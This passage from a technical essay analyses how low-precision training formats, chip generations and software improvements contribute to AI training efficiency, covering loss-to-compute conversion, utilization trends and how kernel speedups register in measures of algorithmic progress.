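Here *N* and *D* are again parameters and training tokens, and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. If a developer increases *N* and *D* together in the best proportion, the reducible loss *L* − *E* falls in proportion to *C*^(−*γ*), where *C* is training compute and *γ* = *αβ* / (*α* + *β*). When a format raises the loss by Δ*L*, returning to the original loss multiplies the compute by about

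*k* = ((*L* − *E* + Δ*L*) / (*L* − *E*))^(1/*γ*).

If the loss is 2.00, with *E* = 1.70 and *γ* = 0.15 (close to the values Hoffmann and colleagues fitted), a 1% rise adds 0.02, so *k* = (0.32 / 0.30)^6.67 ≈ 1.54. Offsetting a 1% rise in loss therefore takes about 54% more compute. It takes so much because most of the loss is irreducible, so 1% of the total is almost 7% of the part that training can still reduce.

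NVIDIA directly measured how a loss gap converts to extra compute by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4, which has coarser scales than NVFP4. The final loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so closing a gap of one percentage point took about 36% more compute. The formula gives 48% with the values above. The measured rate is the better guide for models of this size and training length, but it is approximate because both loss gaps are rounded.

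In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an improved recipe, and its final loss was just under 1.2% above BF16's. At NVIDIA's rate, removing that gap takes 1.36^1.2 ≈ 1.45 times the compute. If NVFP4 speeds up training by 1.59 times, as it did for Llama 3 8B, the net gain is 1.59 / 1.45 ≈ 1.10. The table repeats the calculation for other loss gaps, using NVIDIA's measured rate and the scaling-law formula.

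| Format and speedup | Loss gap | Extra compute to remove it | Net gain over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 1.33× | 0.25% | 8–12% | 1.19–1.23× |
| NVFP4, 1.59× | 0.4% | 13–19% | 1.33–1.41× |
| NVFP4, 1.59× | 0.8% | 28–41% | 1.12–1.24× |
| NVFP4, 1.59× | 1.2% | 45–67% | 0.95–1.10× |
| NVFP4, 1.59× | 1.5% | 59–89% | 0.84–1.00× |

By this measure, 4-bit training with a gap above 1% is no better than FP8, and a gap of 1.5% cancels the whole speedup. The same calculation applies to Hu's fast kernels. The run at 37,200 tokens per second ended 2.11% above the BF16 loss, and a more cautious recipe at 27,100 ended 0.87% above it. At NVIDIA's rate, the net gain is 1.03 for the faster run and 1.10 for the cautious one. Both figures are probably too low, because Hu trained on only 160 billion tokens, and extra data reduces loss faster at that scale. Even so, the higher loss cancels most or all of the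 faster run's advantage.

Developers can avoid much of the penalty by finishing in higher precision. In NVIDIA's longest experiment, the gap widened mainly at the end, when the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) falls. Switching to BF16 for that phase reduced the gap. With the last 20% of tokens in BF16, a speedup of 1.59 becomes 1 / (0.8/1.59 + 0.2) ≈ 1.42. Fishman and colleagues did this with Dory1.0-4B, training it on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and then 1.5 trillion in BF16 as the learning rate fell. Because the 4-bit speedup was only 20%, this saved less than 15% over all 6 trillion tokens.

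A developer might also reasonably accept a small loss gap if the model performs its tasks equally well. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after 4-bit training, and 62.62% after FP8 training. Its average on coding tests was 56.7% after 4-bit training and 59.5% after FP8 training. These scores are weak evidence either way, because variation in benchmark scores between training runs can easily hide the effect of a 1% loss gap. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same models three times with one recipe, MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6–10% of their value, while training loss varied by less than 0.1%.

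### What training runs in 8 and 4 bits have shown

DeepSeek-V3 is the main historical example of large-scale FP8 training. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training. DeepSeek tested the format on two smaller models but did not train a second full-sized model in BF16 for comparison. Its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits while adding up FP8 products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a preliminary test. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

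The table covers the main comparisons. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) contributes a small-scale result.

| Source | Format | Model size | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | FP8 | 16 billion and 230 billion | About 1 trillion | Below 0.25% |
| NVIDIA (2025) | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Below 1%, then just over 1.5% (against FP8) |
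| NVIDIA (2025) | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | About 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 31.6 billion (3.2 billion active) | 1 trillion | Below 0.81% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* | NVFP4 | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVFP4 | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Below 0.4% on average |

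All gaps are relative to BF16 unless marked otherwise. DeepSeek describes a gap of 0.25% as within the randomness of training. Agrusa and colleagues found much less variation between repeated runs, so a gap near 0.25% could be a real effect of lower precision.

Short experiments can be misleading. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that the weaker recipes often looked better at first. With every linear layer in NVFP4, their 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for about 300 billion tokens and then diverged, meaning that its loss rose instead of falling. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented this. A developer who tested the all-4-bit version for only 100 billion tokens would have seen the speedup but not the divergence.

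NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest 4-bit run in the table and reports the smallest 4-bit gap. NVIDIA measured the gap by branching off from the main run after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continuing each branch for 74 billion tokens entirely in BF16, rather than training a second copy in BF16. At the end of the branches, the 4-bit run's loss was 0.33% above the first, 0.34% above the second and 0.03% above the third. The 0.03% gap is less encouraging than it looks, because training became unstable in both formats after the third branch point and their losses converged.

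The branches also started from 16-bit copies of weights that the model had learned in 4 bits. They show how much switching to BF16 lowers the loss within 74 billion tokens, which could be less than the full difference from a model trained in BF16 throughout. But the gap barely changed between 5 and 10 trillion tokens, so there is no sign that the 4-bit penalty was growing quickly.

Ultra's speedup is less clear because NVIDIA's August 2026 figures give its speed only in MXFP8. For Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model with the same general design and 4-bit recipe, NVFP4 was only 2–4% faster than MXFP8. If Ultra's gain was similar, a loss gap of 0.3% relative to MXFP8 would have cancelled it.

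### Does the penalty grow with scale?

Scaling laws for precision differ on whether a larger budget makes low precision more or less attractive. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) treats a model trained with fewer bits as though it had fewer parameters. *Quartet* (2025) also treats coarse arithmetic in the backward pass as a reduction in training tokens. Under both laws, a developer can compensate for lower precision by increasing parameters or data by a fixed factor, however large the run. According to *Quartet*, 4-bit training would have been the best use of compute for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

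Kim, Saha and colleagues argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) that part of the penalty never goes away. In a simple example, a single weight has an ideal value of 0.25, but the chip rounds the weight to a whole number whenever it is used, so the best available value is 0. While the rounded weight is 0, each update raises the stored weight until it rounds to 1, and the next update lowers it again. The rounded weight is 1 in one step out of four, so the average loss is three times the best achievable, however long training lasts. Biased rounding of gradients can have a similar lasting effect.

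Their law therefore adds a constant loss for each pass:

*L* = (*A* (*ρ*_N *N*)^(−*α*) + *B* (*ρ*_D *D*)^(−*β*))^*γ* + *ε*_f + *ε*_b + *E*.

The factors *ρ*_N and *ρ*_D reduce the effective parameters and tokens, and *ε*_f and *ε*_b are the persistent errors from the forward and backward passes. (The exponent *γ* is a fitted constant here, unrelated to the one in the conversion formula.)

A persistent error takes proportionally more compute to offset as models improve. With the illustrative compute exponent of 0.15, offsetting an error of 0.02 takes 58% more compute when the reducible loss is 0.30, but 160% more when it is 0.15. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues find that the best precision rises with the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) also finds that, at low precision, adding data beyond a certain amount makes the model worse.

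Kim and colleagues' law predicted the loss of held-out runs better than earlier laws, with up to 11 times lower mean squared error. But their largest model had 0.91 billion parameters and trained on at most 35.8 billion tokens, about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra used about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 30,000 times as much. Its small gap suggests that good recipes can keep the persistent error low at scale, but confirming this would require a full BF16 comparison.

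### When the chip and the format change together

Vendors often compare a new chip using its newest number format with an old chip using an older format. NVIDIA reports that GB200s using NVFP4 trained Llama 3.1 405B 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips using FP8. This ratio combines the effects of a new chip, a new format and newer software, so it doesn't isolate the format's contribution.

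According to NVIDIA's chart, GB200s using FP8 were already 2.2 times as fast as Hopper in the previous MLPerf round, which leaves a factor of about 1.45 for NVFP4 and six months of software work. To separate these two, we need to compare both formats on the same chips with the same software. In NVIDIA's February 2026 release, NVFP4 was 1.36 times as fast as FP8 for this model on GB200s. This suggests that the format accounted for most of the 1.45 and other software changes for about 7%, but the benchmark runs used different settings.

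The June 2026 release separates the effects of chip and precision more cleanly for the same model. In FP8, an H100 processed 326 tokens per second and a GB200 processed 843, or 2.59 times as many. Switching the GB200 to NVFP4 raised its speed to 1,166, a further factor of 1.38. Attributing the combined ratio of 3.58 to either change alone would greatly overstate its effect. The H100 test used 1,024 chips and the GB200 test used 256, which probably makes the chip factor slightly too large.

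NVIDIA's claim that the GB300 trains up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 has the same problem. Both used NVFP4, but the company attributes the gain to faster 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit together. In the June figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the GB300 was 1.24 times as fast as the GB200 in FP8 and 1.21 times as fast in NVFP4, so its 50% higher peak 4-bit speed brought no visible extra benefit for this model.

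### Hardware, software or algorithm?

The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so no software update can give it the NVFP4 speedup. This is the main reason to count lower precision as a hardware gain. The European Commission's formula for training compute does so by using the format's own peak throughput. NVIDIA counts the same change among "continued software improvements" when it compares GB200s in successive MLPerf rounds. This is also reasonable, since a developer who already owns GB200s can turn on NVFP4 by changing a setting.

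Lower precision is arguably an algorithmic change because the format alters what the model learns. Training in 4 bits works only with techniques such as randomized rounding of gradients, and in the scaling laws its effect is equivalent to having fewer parameters or less data. Recipes can also improve while the chip and format stay the same. Agrusa and colleagues reduced the loss gap by 0.24 to 0.36 percentage points compared with NVIDIA's earlier recipe. By NVIDIA's conversion between loss and compute, that is equivalent to 8–12% of training compute, provided the new recipe runs as fast.

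The label depends on what an analyst holds fixed. Keeping the chips fixed makes the switch a software gain, while comparing chip generations makes most of it a hardware gain. The danger is double counting, for example by including the GB200's fourfold 4-bit peak in a hardware trend and then adding the 1.59-fold speedup to a software trend. Keeping three factors separate avoids this:

net gain = peak ratio × utilization ratio × quality factor.

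For the 8-billion-parameter example, the peak ratio is 4, the utilization ratio is 1.59 / 4 ≈ 0.40, and the quality factor is 1 / 1.45 ≈ 0.69. Their product is the net gain of 1.10. An analyst can assign the first factor to hardware, the second to software and the third to algorithms, or group them differently, without changing the net gain.

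## How much software has added to frontier training across chip generations

In the H100 and GB300 records, software made the same chips train 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast within a year. Utilization in the largest training runs has risen far more slowly. If it had grown by even a factor of 1.3 a year from 30% in 2019, it would have passed 100% by 2024, which is impossible. Developers keep moving to faster chips, larger clusters and sparser models, all of which make it harder to keep the chips busy, and much of the software work goes into offsetting the resulting loss in utilization.

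### What drives growth in training compute

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the duration, the peak throughput of each chip and the utilization. Its annual growth factor is therefore the product of the growth factors of those four quantities. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the first three for the largest models since 2018:

| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
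|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | About 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | About 33% |
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | About 27% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | – |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For peak throughput, that is 0.344 (ln 1.41) divided by 1.294, or 27%.

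The three factors multiply to 3.65, below the direct estimate of 4.17. Epoch AI attributes this gap, a factor of about 1.14, to missing data rather than growth in utilization, since many models lack a figure for one of the three. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27 times a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

Epoch AI also estimated that utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth in compute (0–12%). It left this out of its main result because only 22 models had a utilization figure and the trend was small. The interval includes no growth, and different counting rules add further uncertainty.

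At these rates, six years of growth would multiply training compute by about 5,300 and utilization by 1.8 (range 1.0 to 3.0).

Utilization could soon account for a larger share without faster improvement in software. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped growing and the other trends continued, utilization's share would rise from 7% to 10% because compute would be growing more slowly.

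### Why utilization doesn't keep rising

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024) compares the same Llama training job on A100s and H100s, using the best parallelism settings for each. MFU was 59.67% on the A100 and 40.77% on the H100. The H100's BF16 peak is more than three times the A100's, but its memory and the links between chips in a server are only about 50% faster. Matrix multiplications therefore finish sooner, leaving less computation time to overlap with communication.

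The H100 was still much faster than the A100. Multiplying each chip's MFU by its peak gives 186 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 403 for the H100, so useful throughput rose by a factor of 2.2 while the peak rose by a factor of 3.2. To match the A100's utilization on the H100, engineers would have had to make the job run 1.46 times as fast. That is slightly less than the 1.57-fold BF16 gain on GPT-3 during 2024, so most of a year's software progress on the H100 could have gone into regaining the A100's utilization.

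Larger clusters have a similar effect. Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest as needed. Going from 128 to 2,048 H100s reduced throughput per chip by 37% because fetching took longer while computation time did not increase. (Power per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so a chip waiting for data uses nearly as much electricity as a busy one.) At 2,048 chips, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53%. If that gain is measured from the same run that showed the 37% drop, tensor parallelism brought the large cluster back to 0.63 × 1.53 ≈ 96% of the small cluster's throughput per chip.

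The loss is harder to recover when a developer adds chips to finish the same batch sooner. With the batch fixed at 32 sequences, MFU fell from 40% on 16 chips to below 15% on 256, even with the best settings at each size. When the batch grows with the cluster, utilization can stay fairly steady, as it did in SemiAnalysis' tests of Llama 3 405B on 576 to 2,304 H100s.

Software may be unable to compensate for data movement limits beyond a certain training scale. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) presents a theoretical model of three-month runs on the technology of the time. In this model, moving data within and between chips starts to reduce utilization significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs become infeasible above about 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise both limits.

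The effect of sparser models on MFU is hard to isolate. SemiAnalysis found that Google Cloud's older H100 machines had about 10% lower MFU than average on dense models of around 70 billion parameters, but 15–20% lower on mixture-of-experts models. This is likely because their network is slower, which matters more when tokens have to be sent to their experts. Beam, the sparse model that Reflection trained on GB300s, reached 21% MFU in steady state, about half of Llama 3's 41%. But each of Beam's chips performed about 470 TFLOP/s of useful operations, compared with about 406 for Llama 3's. The two runs also differ in how they count operations and in cluster size, so sparsity explains only part of the MFU gap.

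### Observed change and counterfactual gain

The amount software has added can mean the observed change in utilization between training runs from different years. It can also mean the counterfactual gain, which is how much faster today's runs are than they would be if nobody had improved the software.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives an example in which the answers differ. A developer has a utilization of 60% and buys more chips. Communication problems on the larger cluster reduce utilization to 40%, and engineers rewrite the software until utilization returns to 60%. The observed change is zero, but without the rewrite the cluster would be two-thirds as fast, so the counterfactual gain is a factor of 1.5.

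In general, let *U*(*s*, *h*) be the utilization with software from year *s* on the chips, cluster and model of year *h*. Then

*U*(2026, 2026) / *U*(2024, 2024) = [*U*(2026, 2026) / *U*(2024, 2026)] × [*U*(2024, 2026) / *U*(2024, 2024)].

The left side is the observed change. On the right, the first ratio is the counterfactual gain, and the second is the loss from running old software on the new setup. In Byrnes's example this is 1.0 = 1.5 × 0.67.

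Published figures allow a rough estimate of the counterfactual gain. Epoch AI estimates the observed change at 1.1 times a year. Utilization fell from 59.67% on the A100 to 40.77% on the H100, a factor of about 0.68. At Epoch AI's trend of 1.41 times a year, peak throughput takes about 3.4 years to grow as much as it did between those two chips, so the yearly loss is a factor of about 0.89. Dividing the observed change by this loss gives a counterfactual gain of about 1.23 times a year. If developers change generations every two years instead, the gain is about 1.33 times a year.

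Over six years, that comes to a factor of 3.5 to 5.6, compared with an observed change of 1.8. This range is also close to the lower end of the same-chip gains, so the slow rise in utilization is compatible with the fast progress on individual chips. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out larger clusters and sparser models, and because the software in the A100–H100 comparison had already been tuned for the H100 for two years. It also rests on one workload and one change of chip.

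The counterfactual gain can't be added directly to Epoch AI's shares. Part of it comes from the work that turns a chip's higher peak speed into actual speed, and that higher peak is already counted as a hardware gain in the decomposition.

### Running old software on new chips

The most direct way to measure the counterfactual gain is to run old software on new chips. Researchers have done this with attention kernels. Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that its kernel reached up to 335 TFLOP/s on an H100, or 34% of the BF16 peak, without using any of the chip's new features. A year later, *FlashAttention-3*, redesigned for the H100, reached up to 740 TFLOP/s, or 75%. In direct comparisons, the new kernel was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as the old one, which is the counterfactual gain for this one operation.

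The next chip required another redesign. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the BF16 peak rose from 1,000 TFLOP/s on the H100 to 2,250 on the B200, but the bandwidth of the fast on-chip memory and the number of units that compute exponentials did not change. Suppose the exponentials in the softmax take half as long as the matrix multiplications on an H100, and the kernel does both at once. The exponentials then add no time. On a B200, the multiplications take 1/2.25, or 44%, of their old time, but the exponentials still take 50% of that old time, so they now limit the kernel's speed. *FlashAttention-4* reached up to 1,613 TFLOP/s on the B200, or 71% of peak. The best attention kernel therefore had slightly lower utilization in 2026 than in 2024.

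It is much harder to do this for a whole training run, for several reasons.

Old software may not run on a newer chip at all, since kernels for the H100 may fail to compile for a B200. Even within one generation, kernels don't always transfer. *MpFA* (2026), a paper on low-precision attention, reports that kernels for NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell chips can't fully exploit the data-center version, which needs kernels designed around its different data path. If the old code doesn't run, the gain is infinite by definition, which isn't a useful estimate. The experimenter therefore has to allow some porting, and the estimate depends on how much.

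Old software also doesn't support newer number formats. A 2022 training system has no code for NVFP4, so testing it on a GB200 would mean using BF16 and counting the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic as a software gain.

A developer limited to old software would also train a different model. Software without efficient routing would run DeepSeek-V3 extremely slowly, but nobody with such software would have chosen that design. Comparing old and new software on DeepSeek-V3 would therefore show a large gain, but that gain would be a poor measure of how much capability the better software had added.

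Finally, frontier developers keep their training software private, and a realistic test would occupy thousands of chips for no other purpose.

A practical substitute is to compare the first software that works on a new chip with the mature version. For DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, this gives a factor of 1.7. The comparison omits whatever engineers did before the first release, so it probably underestimates the full counterfactual gain.

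The same immaturity affects comparisons between chips, as it did with the GB200 and GB300. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan, Nishball and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineering samples of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system delivered 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt when running DeepSeek-R1. The gap was even wider when compared with the GB200's performance in its early months in 2025. These comparisons are for running a model, not training one.

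### The dispute over Byrnes's estimate

The first version of Byrnes's post put the gain from system optimizations at up to 20 times. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter replied that the utilization of large training runs had varied by less than a factor of two over six years. The table compares the reply's figures for its five runs with those the developers published.

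| Run | Commenter's figure | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 30% on one V100 | 30% on one chip, but about 23% on 512 |
| PaLM, 2022 | 46% on 6,000 TPU v4 | 46.2% on 6,144 |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 38–43% on 16,000 H100 | 38–41% on 16,384, and 43% on 8,192 |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 55% on 12,000 GPUs | 55.2% on 12,288, with a modified model |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 39% "BF16-equivalent" on 32,000 H100 | 390 TFLOP/s per chip in FP8, which is 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak |

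The individual figures are accurate, but including the single V100 affects the conclusion. A single chip never waits for other chips, so it represents a large run poorly. With its 30% as the lowest figure, the highest, 55%, is 1.8 times the lowest. With the 23% that Megatron-LM reached on 512 chips, the ratio is 2.4. Google's PaLM paper puts GPT-3, from 2020, at 21.3%, which would make the ratio 2.6.

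Even so, the commenter is right that there has been no dramatic rise. The increase from 23% in 2019 to Llama 3's 41% in 2024 is a factor of 1.12 per year, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate from 22 models. Most of that increase came before 2023. The runs since PaLM show no clear trend, and Llama 4's figure would be the lowest in the table if measured against the peak for its own format.

Byrnes accepted the point about utilization and rewrote the estimate in February 2026. For a fixed setup, Byrnes now guesses that the gain is perhaps 20-fold over an early, hasty implementation and 3-fold over one that engineers have already worked on for many months. Byrnes also argues that neither gain can continue exponentially, because each setup has a limit.

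The same-chip measurements provide a check on the guesses. A 20-fold gain in a fixed format requires a starting utilization of 5% or less. Some untuned code is nearly that slow. Gemma 4 26B started at 6.4% in the InfraRSI tests, so it could gain at most 16-fold. But a frontier developer would not begin a large run with code that slow. A threefold gain requires a starting utilization of 33% or less. NVIDIA's public software had already reached 34% for GPT-3 on the H100 in January 2024, and the actual gain that year was 1.57-fold.

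So 3 times looks too high for a well-tuned dense model, although it would be possible for a sparse one. Besides kernels and compilers, Byrnes's category also includes lower precision, which raises peak throughput, and speculative decoding, which speeds up inference but not ordinary pretraining.

Small models provide weaker evidence. Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks and costs about 600 times less to train than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. He suggests dividing this into 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 8 from better data and 2.5 from optimizations. A gain of 2.5 times over seven years is 1.14 times a year, again close to Epoch AI's figure, but Byrnes chose the factors to give a plausible account and did not measure them. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as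 possible on eight H100s, one PyTorch upgrade cut the time by 9%.

Much of the original disagreement came from comparing different quantities. The commenter's figures measure the observed change across different chips and clusters, while Byrnes's figures measure gains on one setup from a chosen starting point. A 20-fold gain on one badly tuned setup is compatible with flat utilization at the frontier, so multiplying frontier compute by 20 because of it would be a serious mistake.

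### The ceiling on utilization

By Byrnes's argument about limits, a run at 40% utilization could become at most 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 times as fast on the same chips in the same format, however good the software became. The practical limit is lower. Pedersen and colleagues measured a ceiling of 74% on an H100, which would allow a speedup of at most 0.74 / 0.40 = 1.85 times. A real training step also contains operations other than matrix multiplication, so it cannot reach even 74%.

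The table shows how soon a run that starts at 40% would reach these limits at different rates of improvement.

| Gain in utilization per year | Years to reach 74% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10× (Epoch AI's trend) | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.30× | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1.57× (GPT-3 in BF16, 2024) | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The fastest same-chip gains therefore can't last more than a year or two from this starting point. Software also couldn't replace training time as a source of growth for long. If runs stopped getting longer, utilization would have to rise by a factor of 1.53 a year to make up the difference, and it would reach its 100% limit in just over two years.

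Sparse models have more room for improvement. Beam's steady-state utilization of 21% leaves room for a theoretical speedup of 4.8x. The possible speedup rises to about 7x if we include time lost to restarts and interruptions, which better software can also reduce.

### Do new chips and formats reset the ceiling?

The 2.5-fold limit applies to a fixed chip and format, but developers rarely keep the same ones for long. An H100 at 40% of its BF16 peak performs 396 TFLOP/s. DataCrunch, a cloud company, lists the GB200's dense 4-bit peak as 10,000 TFLOP/s, about 25 times as much. Judged by throughput alone, the 2.5-fold limit could seem to matter little.

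Nearly all of that room comes from the chip, however. The factor of 25 is the original 2.5 multiplied by a tenfold increase in peak throughput, which Epoch AI's decomposition counts under chip speed. Some of that increase comes from using more electricity. According to SemiAnalysis, the 700-watt B100 has a BF16 peak of 1,750 TFLOP/s, 77% above the H100's, and liquid cooling and more power raise this to 2,500 in the GB200.

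In NVIDIA's June 2026 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 405B trained at about 40% of the FP8 peak on the H100 and about 28% of the 4-bit peak on the GB200, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Peak speed rose by a factor of 5.1 between the two, but throughput rose by a factor of only 3.6. The new chip and format therefore raised the ceiling on further software gains from 2.5 times to about 3.5 times, in inverse proportion to utilization.

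Smaller number formats can't keep speeding up training. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit, and the most recent halving, from 8 to 4 bits, made training only 1.02 to 1.41 times as fast in NVIDIA's benchmarks.

New chips could keep resetting the ceiling for much longer, which would affect the observed change and the counterfactual gain differently. Suppose each generation reduces the utilization of old software by the same proportion as the move from the A100 to the H100, and engineers restore it to 40% every time. After three generations, the observed change would be zero, but software that nobody had updated would be running at 40% × 0.68³ ≈ 13%. The counterfactual gain would therefore be a factor of 3.1, and it would keep growing with every new chip. Byrnes is right that optimizations can't compound indefinitely on one setup. They can compound across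 generations, but only when measured against software that was never updated for the new chips.

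## Where software speedups appear in measures of algorithmic progress and effective compute

Forecasters often describe AI progress in terms of algorithmic progress and effective compute. Both are measured in operations rather than hours or dollars, so a faster kernel doesn't show up in them where a reader might expect it. The terminology is also confusing because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "software" to mean better algorithms, data and training techniques, while the software speedups discussed so far change only throughput, not the model or data.

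### Formal definitions

Let *C*_Y(*L*) be the smallest training compute, in FLOP, that reaches a loss of *L* with the methods of year *Y*. Algorithmic progress since a reference year *Y*₀ is the ratio

*G* = *C*_Y₀(*L*) / *C*_Y(*L*),

and the effective compute of a run that uses *C* operations is

*C*_eff = *G* × *C*.

If new methods reach a given loss with a third of the operations, *G* is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed that many operations to train an equally good model.

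Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate *G* from published models. They take the scaling law for parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and let each parameter and token count for more every year:

*N*_eff = *N* e^(*α*′(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* e^(*β*′(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

These replace *N* and *D* in the formula for the loss. Since training compute is about 6*ND*, the two growth rates add up, and

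*G* = e^((*α*′ + *β*′)(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

In an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months for a fixed number of actual operations. That makes *α*′ + *β*′ about 0.99 per year, so *G* grows by a factor of e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 per year. Rounding the doubling time to eight months gives the more familiar 2.8.

These formulas don't include time. Suppose a new kernel performs the same operations and makes training 1.5 times as fast. The parameters, tokens and loss stay the same, so *C* and *G* do too, and the run finishes in two-thirds of the time. If the developer instead keeps the chips busy for the original duration, effective compute rises by a factor of 1.5, entirely because *C* rises. Ho and colleagues' introduction lists FlashAttention among the algorithmic improvements in language models, but their method cannot count its speedup as algorithmic progress.

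Measured algorithmic progress depends on which operations an analyst counts. FlashAttention recomputes part of its work, so counting every operation the chips execute would make it look slightly less efficient.

Lower precision can appear to reduce efficiency even with the usual count. In the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, 4-bit training runs faster but needs more compute to reach the same loss. A FLOP-based measure includes only the extra compute, so *G* falls to 1/1.45 ≈ 0.69, although the developer's net gain is about 10%.

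### FLOP, dollars and minutes

The cost of reaching a fixed performance is

cost = *p* × *C* / (*H* × *U*),

where *p* is the price of a chip per second, *H* its peak throughput and *U* the utilization. Cost can therefore fall for three reasons: fewer operations, better utilization, or more peak throughput per dollar. A measure in FLOP includes only the first.

| Measure at fixed performance | Better algorithms and data | Kernels, compilers and scheduling | Lower precision | Better or cheaper chips |
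|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Yes | No | Only the loss of quality | No |
| Chip-hours or minutes on fixed hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip-hours across chip generations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faster chips, but not cheaper ones |
| Dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best-known wall-clock record is the nanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed set of web text reaches 3.28. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the time fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under three minutes in May 2025, a more than 15-fold speedup.

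Between 2024 and 2026, record training runs became roughly 30 times as fast, mostly because they needed fewer operations. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI models to estimate the training FLOP of each record from its published log. Everything other than FLOP reductions made training only about 1.1 times as fast.

This is weak evidence that kernels matter little in general. The starting code already used FlashAttention, fused kernels and torch.compile, so contestants had less left to gain from them. The 1.1 figure is also a net change in utilization, so it doesn't count kernel work that only offsets a slowdown. For example, a new architecture may run slowly until somebody writes a kernel for it.

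The speedrun counts a second saved by a faster kernel the same as a second saved by a better optimizer, and so do studies that build on it. METR (2026), for example, estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and uses this figure to compare human researchers with AI agents. The figure is the cost of improving training speed, not of algorithmic progress as Ho and colleagues define it.

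The ingredients can be measured separately. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small training program and asked them to improve one quantity at a time while meeting a common quality threshold. The original program used 399 million tokens and 239 million FLOP per token in 600 seconds on an A100, which works out to an MFU of 51%. The table gives the best results from searches with Claude Opus 5.

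| Target | Original program | Best result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to reach the threshold | 399 million | 152 million | 2.6× |
| FLOP per token | 239 million | 52 million | 4.6× |
| Seconds to reach the threshold | 600 | 210 | 2.9× |

If the first two gains worked together at the same utilization, training would take about 50 seconds, but no agent came close to that. Each row comes from a different program, and a design that reduces one quantity may increase another or run less efficiently on the chip. So it isn't safe to infer a saving in time from a saving in operations, or to multiply gains from separate searches.

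### From GPT-2 to nanochat

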